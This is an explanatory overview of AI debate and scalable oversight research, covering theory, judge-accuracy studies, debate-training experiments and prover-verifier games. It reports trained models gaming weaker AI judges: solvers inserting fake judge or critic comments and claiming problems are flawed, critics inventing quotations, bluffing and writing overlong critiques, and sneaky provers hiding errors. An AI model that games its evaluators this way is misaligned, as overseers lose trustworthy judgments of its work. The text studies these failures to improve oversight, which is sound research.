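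Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says there are seven. She must divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. Bob challenges one half, and Alice must then divide her count for that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split (lower + upper) | Bob challenges |
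|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 15 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that 15 is 3 × 5. The judge has done four additions and checked one number instead of 16. For a range of about a billion numbers, 30 additions and one check would be enough. If Alice had said six, she could have split her total truthfully every time, and any challenge from Bob would have ended in a true claim.

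The theorem assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Bob needs computing power because he has to know which half contains the false count, which for a large range means counting the primes himself. The question also has a definite answer, and adding the counts for its parts gives the total. In a simulation with random steps, a dishonest Alice can choose outcomes that are each plausible but extremely unlikely in combination, so no single step exposes her. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

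Questions of value fit these conditions poorly. Deciding how blunt to be with someone whose business plan is unsound requires weighing several considerations at once, and there may be no single step that decides the answer. Irving and colleagues suggest that one agent could summarise the evidence while the other challenges any part of it, but they aren't sure this gives the right result when the considerations can't simply be added together. They also concede that someone could expect debate to work for photographs of cats and dogs and still doubt that it would move people away from mistaken moral feelings.

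### AlphaZero, amplification and market making

According to the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving took inspiration from amplification and AlphaGo. AlphaZero, the successor to DeepMind's AlphaGo, learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. A novice can't tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good, but can watch two copies play on from that move and count the score at the end. Irving and colleagues therefore describe AlphaZero as a debater with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. Self-play also provides a natural curriculum, because each player's opponent improves at the same rate as the player.

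The analogy with Go is weakest at the judge, because a human judge can be flattered or confused, while a Go game is decided by fixed rules. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also points out that few problems come in the form of a two-player zero-sum game. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees stable training. They describe a possible cycle in which both agents become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents such cycles.

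In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, the model answers these, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with the improved model. PSPACE can be defined either by games of polynomial length, like debate, or by recursion of polynomial depth, like amplification, so in theory the two methods should be able to answer similarly hard questions. To find weak points, amplification trains a question-asker to imitate the subquestions people ask, while debate trains an opponent to raise the most damaging points, including ones no person would have thought of. Debate can also be quicker. To find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations, amplification needs about ten rounds of pairwise comparison, but in debate the opponent can name a better destination than the one proposed.

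Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, replaces the two debaters with a forecaster and an adversary. The forecaster predicts what a person will conclude about a question after hearing a series of arguments. The adversary supplies the arguments and earns more reward the further they move the forecast. Suppose the forecaster gives a 90% chance that the person will endorse a business plan. The adversary points out that the plan brings in no money for three years, and is rewarded when the forecast drops to 30%. The forecaster learns to match the person's final verdict, so next time it will allow for the objection from the start. Ideally, training settles when the adversary can find no argument that moves the forecast, which then serves as the system's answer. The method needs no fixed advocates because a single adversary argues for whichever side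 the forecaster underrates. But the forecaster is still trained to predict what a person believes after hearing the arguments, and a false argument that people cannot see through would change that belief too.

### What criticism does to the score

The business plan example shows how much a critic could reduce flattery. At β = 0.05, the flattering answer scored 1, the honest one scored 0.5, and flattery made up 96% of the optimal policy's answers. Suppose a critic now points out the plan's flaws, and the judge lowers the flattering answer's score to 0.4 while leaving the honest answer's at 0.5. The odds of flattery become (0.001/0.999) × exp(−0.1/0.05), so its share falls to about 0.01%, below the reference model's 0.1%.

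In a zero-sum game, however, the critic earns just as much reward for lowering an honest answer's score. Suppose its bluffs reduce that score to 0.1, perhaps by persuading the judge that the warnings about the plan are overcautious. Flattery now scores 0.3 higher than honesty, and its share rises to about 29%. That is much better than 96%, but the policy still flatters nearly 300 times as often as the reference model.

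Only the difference between the two scores matters. To keep flattery below 1%, true criticism has to lower the flattering answer's score by about 0.38 more than false criticism lowers the honest answer's score. The scheme therefore depends on true criticism moving the judge more than false criticism does, and a more skilful critic helps only if it widens that gap.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

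A dishonest debater can also win without fooling its opponent. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, Alice defends a false conclusion with a long argument, say of 100 steps. Every step is plausible, but one is wrong, and neither agent knows which. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is false, but he has to pick a step to dispute. If he picks at random, he has one chance in 100 of finding the error. Otherwise the judge finds the step sound and Alice wins. Judges can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because a sound argument of 100 steps looks the same to them. The prime-counting game avoids the problem by giving Bob enough computing power to find the false half every time.

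In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras reduced the computing power the honest debater needs. In their games, the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with only a feasible amount of computation. But that debater must still be able to carry out a correct procedure step by step, and an argument built from hunches and partial evidence may not contain such a procedure.

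The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to address obfuscation. The prover breaks its argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true, without having to identify the false one. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The game continues with that subclaim until it reaches something the judge can check. In the example, the estimator can give every step 99%. If the conclusion needs all 100 steps and their errors are independent, its probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge should not accept it. To rescue the argument, the prover would have to show that some estimate is badly wrong, but it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

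An honest prover with a sound argument of the same structure would face the same problem. The estimator could take one percentage point off the probability of every step, and no single estimate would be wrong enough to be worth challenging. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of their subclaims change slightly. For example, a conclusion that rests on the majority of 100 independent measurements is stable, because taking one point off each measurement's probability of being correct lowers the expected number of correct measurements by only one. The guarantee also requires that the prover can find such an argument, that the estimator has computing power comparable to the prover's, that the judge is reliable about the final subclaims, and that training brings both models close to their best play. Nobody knows how many practical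 questions have stable arguments, and moral questions may be less likely than most to have them.

### Do judges reach better verdicts?

Researchers can test the premise about the judge without training any debaters, by showing debates to judges and comparing the verdicts with known answers. The 2018 paper contains a first experiment of this kind. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. Two agents, one honest and one lying, could see the whole image. Each claimed a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest agent won 88.9% of the games, or 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit at the start. But the agents had more information than the judge rather than better reasoning, and they couldn't lie about a pixel.

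Later studies found the same distinction. Elasky and colleagues recount that debate often beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, when the debaters had read a passage that the judge could not see. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Consultancy was also sometimes a weak baseline. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, mentions an earlier study in which the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If half the consultants argue for the wrong answer, such a judge is right only half the time.

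Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. Their judges saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, and their consultants argued only for solutions they had written. In the debates, a critic read the solution and agreed or disagreed with it. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The study scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores for identifying correct solutions and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

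| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Correct verdicts in which the judge checked the solution itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
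| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. With only five pairings, it is still a hypothesis that these differences explain when debate helps. The main benefit was that judges approved fewer wrong solutions, since approving them would teach a policy to produce more.

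Two features of the study limit its support for the 2018 argument. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and dropping the rebuttals changed few verdicts. The theoretical power of debate comes from many rounds of narrowing, so these experiments give little evidence about it. The critic could also agree with a correct solution, so it had no need to bluff. The forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* acknowledges in its discussion that this form of debate is not adversarial. The experiments show that some judges can use a good critic's opinion, but not how the same judges would cope with a critic that attacks correct solutions.

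Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested how well judges could identify the truth when one debater argued for a falsehood. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose the statement they thought was true before and after reading the arguments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, whereas with a single consultant it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain the low initial accuracy.

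True arguments moved these readers more than false ones, as the premise requires, but the readers were still wrong about four times in ten, compared with five in ten for random guessing. Whether such a weak signal could train a model depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern that a debater could learn to exploit. More confident verdicts were more often correct. In a larger pool that included the judges from a group experiment, 61.3% of all verdicts after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

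The AI judges' results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not statistically significant, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models probably knew many of the facts already and had less to gain than people did, so the comparison with people isn't quite fair. When the researchers instructed models to start from false beliefs, debate corrected some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, but Carro and colleagues caution that the models may have been following the instruction instead of weighing the arguments. Still, Gemma-3-4B's fall to roughly chance shows that debate can lead a weak judge to give wrong answers to questions it would otherwise get right.

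Irving and colleagues had suggested that several judges might do better than one. When Carro and colleagues grouped the human judges and took majority votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Panels of AI judges made no significant gain from debate, regardless of how they reached their decision. In three-judge panels built from a single model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it in 17.7%. In panels that mixed different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones, though with three judges the difference between the two kinds of panel could be due to chance.

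An alternative is to ask the models to settle their disagreement themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 expert-level questions where two strong models disagreed and one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer, while in the collaborative version, the models looked for the specific point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which answered only 19.6% of the questions correctly on their own.

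| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| A collaborative discussion | 62.1% |
| No judge: always take the more accurate model's answer | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always right, so guessing would score 50%. On average, these judges did no better than chance after a debate, and were less accurate than when the models did not reply to each other. This is evidence against the premise when the judge is very weak, although the results varied widely between question sets. The models in each pair were also less evenly matched than the 2018 argument requires, because one was right about twice as often as the other on these questions.

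The collaborative result is less useful for oversight than it looks. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. The judge therefore offered almost no protection when both models settled on the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model would undermine either method. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both agents for honest behaviour but saw that the agents might agree on a consistent set of lies. Collaboration may be a good way to consult models that people already trust, but using it as a reward to train untrusted models removes the opponent, the only participant with a reason to object.

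Training would select arguments that persuade a particular judge, but Elasky and colleagues, Carro and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues did not do this in their main comparisons. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* describes how to add this pressure without training, by sampling many proposals and critiques and selecting among them. In its simplest form, the procedure scores each proposal after its most damaging critique and picks the one with the highest score. If the flattering answer ends on 0.4 and the honest one on 0.1, it picks the flattering one whenever both are in the sample. Arcadia Alignment worries that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate. Its researchers therefore measure whether the winning proposals are correct, and they regard success at this stage as necessary but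 not sufficient for debate to work as training.

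## Debate as training: what the experiments found

The first experiments that trained debaters tested whether a judge stays accurate once the debaters have learned to persuade it. An attempt in 2023 found no significant improvement. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first positive result.

### Debaters with assigned sides

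Arnesen and colleagues used questions about short stories that the debaters, but not the judge, could read. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model debated for two rounds, each defending an assigned answer, and could quote from the story. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to act as the judge, because the standard version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

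They trained the debaters with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. At each turn the debater wrote two speeches and the debate continued from both. A speech's reward r was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. Ordinary DPO records only which speech did better, but this variant also uses the margin, setting the probability that speech 0 is preferable to speech 1 at

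P = σ(7(r₀ − r₁))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the two speeches led to confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, the target is σ(1.4), or about 80%.

The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate on debates between trained models. Consultants trained with the same judge also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

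Very little of debate's advantage came from the debaters answering each other. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two opposing consultants who had not seen each other's arguments, and 77% with a debate. One-round debates, which left no room for replies, worked just as well as two-round debates.

Having an opponent seems to have mattered more during training. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start, while the consultants tended to quote less and repeat themselves. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. The correlation between win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, apparently because the consultants had learned what one particular judge liked.

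In experiments that assign each debater an answer to defend, debaters cannot switch to a better one. These experiments therefore can't show whether debate teaches a model to give truer answers, which is what a developer would want from it.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the model choose its own answer. Their experiment, published in August 2026, is the most direct comparison so far between debate and one-model training with the same frozen judge. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems were similar to ones from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training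 a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

The researchers compared three protocols. In the baseline, the judge sees only the solver's solution. In the basic debate, it also sees a critique, and in the longest version the solver then writes a rebuttal. The judge votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct, and the players share the reward in proportion to the votes. A rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution it defends. Both players reason privately before writing anything the judge or the opponent can see. A fourth protocol, RLVR, replaces the judge with an answer checker and gives a rough ceiling on performance.

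To train the shared weights, the algorithm picks one turn at random for each problem. It generates the earlier turns once, samples several versions of the chosen turn, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. Only the chosen turn contributes to the update, so in the basic debate about half of each batch trains the solver and the other half trains the critic. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep two-player training stable.

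### The peak and what came after it

| Training signal | Runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 3 | 0.7263 |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 4 | 0.7474 |
| Answer checker | 1 | 0.7730 |

Replacing the judge with an answer checker raised the peak by 0.0467, and adding a critic raised it by 0.0211, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. That percentage is uncertain because the checker's peak comes from a single run. If the checker's true peak were 0.7585, Kenton and colleagues' lower bound, the same gain would be about 66% of the gap. They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

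Kenton and colleagues put less weight on the 2-point difference than on what happened after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. In debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak, so a developer without an answer key would not have to guess when to stop training. The table makes the baseline look better than it would in practice, because the researchers needed the answer key to find its peak.

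The formula for the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), their measure of the judge's reliability, is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. The MCC fell steadily in the baseline, while in debate it stayed stable for much longer. A falling MCC doesn't by itself show that the policy is exploiting the judge, because it can also fall when the policy stops making obvious mistakes and only subtle ones are left to catch. But the baseline's accuracy was falling too, so a lack of obvious mistakes can't fully explain the drop in its MCC.

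The MCC also exposes hacking by the critic, which the solver's reward would hide. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of these and 5 of the wrong ones, giving an MCC of 0.66. If a critic then learns to bluff so well that the judge accepts only 20 correct solutions and one wrong one, the MCC falls to 0.28. The solver's acceptance rate also falls, from 65% to 21%, whereas one would expect reward hacking to raise it.

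The lower learning rate complicates the comparison. With a quarter of the rate and half of the examples, the debate solver changed more slowly. Slower training delays exploitation as well as improvement, and spreading a rise and fall over more steps makes the peak look flat. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they do not show what the baseline would do at the lower rate. The higher peak is some evidence that debate did more than slow training, because in the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, the height of the peak depends on the quality of the scorer and not on the speed of training. A slower baseline would still be a valuable control.

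### What the solver and the critic learned

The baseline solver learned to insert comments into its solutions as if the judge or a critic had written them. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The solver also wrote in an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

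In one transcript, the solver was given a problem about a secretary who receives nine letters one at a time, each placed on top of the pile, and types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and be typed first, so it counted only the ways to choose which of the first seven letters remained, giving 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type it after some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over every possible set gives 704. The solution also claimed that the critic "can't find flaws" and that the judge would find it an "easy win", although there was no critic. The judge had been told this, and told to ignore persuasive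 language, but it repeated the solution's argument and accepted 128.

With a real critic in the game, the solver did not develop these behaviours, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. In one debate, it minimised an expression by using a value the variables could never reach. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge checked the claim at length, then ruled against the solver. In another, the solver was right and the critic invented an objection about a special case. The judge examined the objection and rejected it.

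The critic became less honest during training. Early on it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" that must confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. Some of its objections were to steps that the solver really had skipped, and others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. A critic with an openly adversarial prompt ended up behaving the same way.

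Elasky and colleagues traced most of the benefit of untrained critics to their opening stance. But if a critic always disagrees, its disagreement alone gives the judge no information. Any help it still provides must come from the content of its objections, or from the solver answering more carefully when its answers will be criticized.

Kenton and colleagues matched each version of the solver against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic to look for the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared. In a cycle, later versions would keep beating slightly earlier opponents without either player getting better overall. The solver's progress became inconsistent after about 40% of training and the critic's after about 25%, but no clear cycle appeared. The test used only opponents from the same run, so it doesn't measure exploitability in the game-theoretic sense, which would require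 training a new critic against a frozen solver.

### Weaker judges and dishonest instructions

To test debate with a larger gap, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself. The baseline hacked this judge fastest, the basic debate held up better, and the debate with a rebuttal did best, on both the MCC and accuracy. With the rebuttal, accuracy came close to that of the basic debate with the normal judge. Preliminary tests with the normal judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal.

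This fits the theory that extra rounds let a weak judge benefit from the debaters' ability. But in the transcripts of the basic debate, the critic made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem and put its accusations in bold and capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, it also used bold and capital letters and accused the critic in turn, though the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. A rebuttal may therefore help partly by counteracting the critic's bluster.

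The researchers also gave the players dishonest instructions. They told the solver to hide an error and reach a wrong answer, and in some runs with the weakened judge they also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. At first the solver obeyed, though it sometimes wrote in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then taught it to ignore the instruction, evidently because solving a problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Accuracy recovered to about the same peak as with honest prompts, both in debate and in the baseline.

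Training on reward thus led the critic to stop following a good instruction and the solver to stop following a bad one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that debate can correct a model that has acquired dishonest aims of its own, since a prompt is a mild test. Training also did not correct the dishonest critic, which kept fabricating arithmetic errors because the weakened judge kept accepting them as real.

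### Would something simpler do?

Two ways of helping the judge without adding an opponent did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, since a correct solution might help it spot a wrong one. The policy hacked this judge faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. In the other, the solver had to break its solution into short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply, possibly because the format left the model less capacity for mathematics.

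Kenton and colleagues also tried debate with a frozen critic. In preliminary runs it did no better than the baseline, and they concluded that the critic must train along with the solver. Arcadia Alignment's experiments suggest otherwise. They select among sampled arguments instead of training, and as Kenton and colleagues summarise them, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. Selection can only choose arguments that the original model produces, so it may understate what training would add. But if a frozen critic turned out to be enough, most of the benefit of debate would come from having any critic, and very little from self-play.

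A further experiment froze the solver and used the answer key to reward the critic in one of two ways. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was correct, but improved slowly when it had to bring the judge to the correct verdict. It could recognise errors that it could not get the judge to accept, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or because the judge seldom changed its verdict. In the main debates the critic has an easier task, since it always argues that the solver is wrong, but a judge that rejects correct criticism still limits what the solver can learn.

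### When the critic hacks the judge

Debate succeeded in these experiments only with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words on each critique. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Kenton and colleagues report in their commentary that accuracy then collapsed. They now regard judge hacking as the default result of debate training with current models unless something restrains the players. With a 150-word limit, the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy stayed stable.

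They argue that the critic's bluffing is acceptable if the solver learns to write solutions that withstand it, because developers deploy only the solver's first response. They compare the critic to "a highly motivated defense attorney", who must make the strongest case whether or not it is true.

One possible reason this can work is that policy gradient methods such as GRPO make the same update when the rewards of all the answers in a group fall by the same amount. Suppose that correct solutions would win 90% of the votes and wrong ones 50%, but a critic that always bluffs lowers these figures to 50% and 10%. The judge now makes far more mistakes about correct solutions, but the incentive to be correct is as strong as before. If the critic becomes so persuasive that every solution earns almost nothing, the difference disappears and the solver has nothing to learn from. That would explain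 why accuracy survived some bluffing but collapsed when the critic won nearly every time.

The 150-word limit keeps the game balanced, but an error may take longer to explain, especially to a weak judge. A critic that can't explain the error within the limit has more reason to resort to emphasis. Kenton and colleagues hope to find other rules, or stronger judges, that would allow longer arguments without giving the critic too much of an advantage.

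The comparison with a lawyer also leaves out a drawback. Because the roles share weights, the network that users receive has been rewarded for inventing quotations, even if it did so in another role. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will catch supervision errors and so prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to cheat in training becomes less trustworthy in general. Rewarding deceptive critiques could work against this. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

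### A similar experiment with a different result

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, with an LLM as the judge. The solver became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, and the judge's reliability fell rather than staying stable.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
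|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Problems | Like the AIME, with room to improve | Harder part of the MATH benchmark, largely solved at the start |
| Length limits | 50 to 150 words for critiques; none on private reasoning | 768 tokens for each piece of reasoning or argument |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose, then stayed near its peak | Rose |
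| Judge | Stable for most of training | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

In the Qwen experiment, critics used harsh, emotive language to declare nearly every solution inadequate. In the four-turn version, the critic sometimes began by agreeing with the solver, then denounced the solution in its last statement, when the solver could no longer reply. With the Llama judge, debate still produced a more accurate solver than training without a critic. With the stronger Qwen judge, which was almost always right at the start, the critic made no clear difference to the solver's accuracy. These accuracy results come from a single random seed.

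Kenton and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the tasks. A critic must argue against every solution, and if 95% of solutions are correct, it can expect to win about one game in 20 by pointing out real errors. It can win the rest only by bluffing. In the Google DeepMind experiment, roughly a quarter to a third of the solutions were wrong, so critics could win more often by finding real errors. This probably contributed to the difference, but it can't fully explain it. On the same problems, critics without word limits also dominated the game, and critics facing the weakened judge fabricated evidence.

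The cap on reasoning is another possible explanation. According to Kenton and colleagues, the other team introduced it because the problems were too easy for the model. A critic with only 768 tokens to check a solution may miss errors it could otherwise have found, which would make bluffing relatively more rewarding. But the Google DeepMind critics had no limit on private reasoning and still hacked the judge when their visible output was also unlimited. Long reasoning is evidently not enough to keep a critic honest. Nobody has varied the length of reasoning alone, so it is unclear how much it helps.

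The strength of the models seems to affect how fast spurious critiques take hold. They took hold more slowly with the stronger judge in the Qwen experiment, and they got worse in the other experiment when the researchers weakened the judge. This agrees with the evidence from untrained debates. *When does debate help a weak judge?* finds that debate helps only if the judge is above some threshold of capability. A strong critic can win by being right when the judge is competent, but may do better by lying when the judge is less competent.

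Word limits have the most direct support, because Kenton and colleagues saw the critic behave differently with and without them, though the runs without limits were preliminary. The Qwen critics had a limit of 768 tokens, which is more than 500 words of English and several times what the other critics had. Short critiques leave less room for a show of certainty, but they don't guarantee honesty, as the results with the weakened judge demonstrate.

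The order of speaking may also matter, because a critic that speaks last can tailor its attack to the solution and never has to defend that attack. In the Qwen experiment, the critic always spoke last. Giving the solver a final rebuttal helped the weakened Google judge, but it also lengthened the debate and gave the solver a second chance to persuade. A cleaner test would have both players write their last statements at the same time.

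The two results conflict less than they appear to. In both, the critic improved the solver's accuracy when the judge was weaker than the policy, and exploited the judge when the rules allowed it. They differ mainly in how much the critic exploited the judge. The evidence that debate improves solvers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes judges reliable.

Basing the rules more closely on theory may not solve the problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train the players of a prover-estimator game on long texts with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, yet they describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

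### From competition problems to questions of value

The judge in the Google DeepMind experiment could often settle a dispute by doing the calculation. It had to rule on the final answer alone, so even after the critic had exposed a flawed step, the judge might still need to work out whether the answer happened to be right. This made the task harder than in debate theory, where a judge only needs to check the disputed step. Questions of value can't be settled by calculation, so a confident critic could more easily call any balance between candour and kindness a serious failure.

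Exploits may also carry over to new questions more easily than ability does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy that learned from the answer checker did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had trained on. The gap was smaller for policies that learned to please the judge. A trick such as impersonating the judge works on every problem, whereas solving a problem takes some mathematics specific to it. If the same is true of advice or ethics, a few exploitable training questions could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

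Kenton and colleagues intend debate for tasks of this kind. They expect AI judges to assess answers while people write the rules of the debate, audit its results and revise it. Where there is no answer key, they suggest testing debate with a stronger judge that is not used in training. This test calls for caution, because the fake refusals in the study of reasoning judges also fooled judges that were not used in training. People would also have to read a sample of the answers, and choose questions on which they trust their own judgment.

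## Training the scorer alongside the model

Debate keeps the judge fixed and gives the policy an opponent. Developers can also retrain the scorer on the policy's latest responses. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in true reward to the policy moving towards responses unlike those in the scorer's training data. Retraining on new examples should correct errors of that kind, but someone or something has to label the new responses as good or bad, as an answer key can in mathematics.

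### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI began with a problem that arises even when the scorer makes almost no mistakes. They trained a model on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for matching the answer key, so nothing in training favored readable solutions. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, most of all on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve.

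Their remedy builds on prover-verifier games, which Anil, Zhang, Wu and Grosse proposed in 2021 and tested in toy experiments. A prover writes a solution, and a verifier estimates whether it is correct. Kirchner and colleagues call the prover checkable if the game is complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Soundness is much harder to test, because it covers attacks that nobody has tried.

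Let v be the verifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a solution is correct, and let c be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For problem x, the prover writes a solution h in its helpful role and a solution s in its sneaky role. The verifier's reward is

R_V = −½ E[l(v(x, h), c(x, h))] − ½ E[l(v(x, s), c(x, s))]

where the loss l is zero only when the estimate equals c. The prover's reward is

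R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h), c(x, h))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s), 1 − c(x, s))]

The reward function r must satisfy two rules. First, a solution that fits its role (correct for the helpful role, incorrect for the sneaky role) always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't. Second, among solutions that fit their role, a more convincing one gets a higher reward.

The verifier moves first in this Stackelberg game. Suppose it could instead choose its rule after seeing the provers' solutions, and only the sneaky prover wrote in capital letters. The verifier could then get a perfect score by rejecting capitals, but it would accept the same mistakes in lower case. A verifier that commits first can't rely on that rule, because the sneaky prover's best response is to switch to lower case.

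The verifier's maximum reward is zero, which it gets if it always distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones. If it gave any incorrect solution a score above zero, a best-responding sneaky prover would use that solution, and the verifier's reward would drop below zero. So at equilibrium, no incorrect solution scores above zero. Kirchner and colleagues prove that reaching this equilibrium is equivalent to having both completeness and soundness, provided that the prover can play any strategy. Language models can't play every strategy, so in practice training aims to approximate the equilibrium.

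### One round of training

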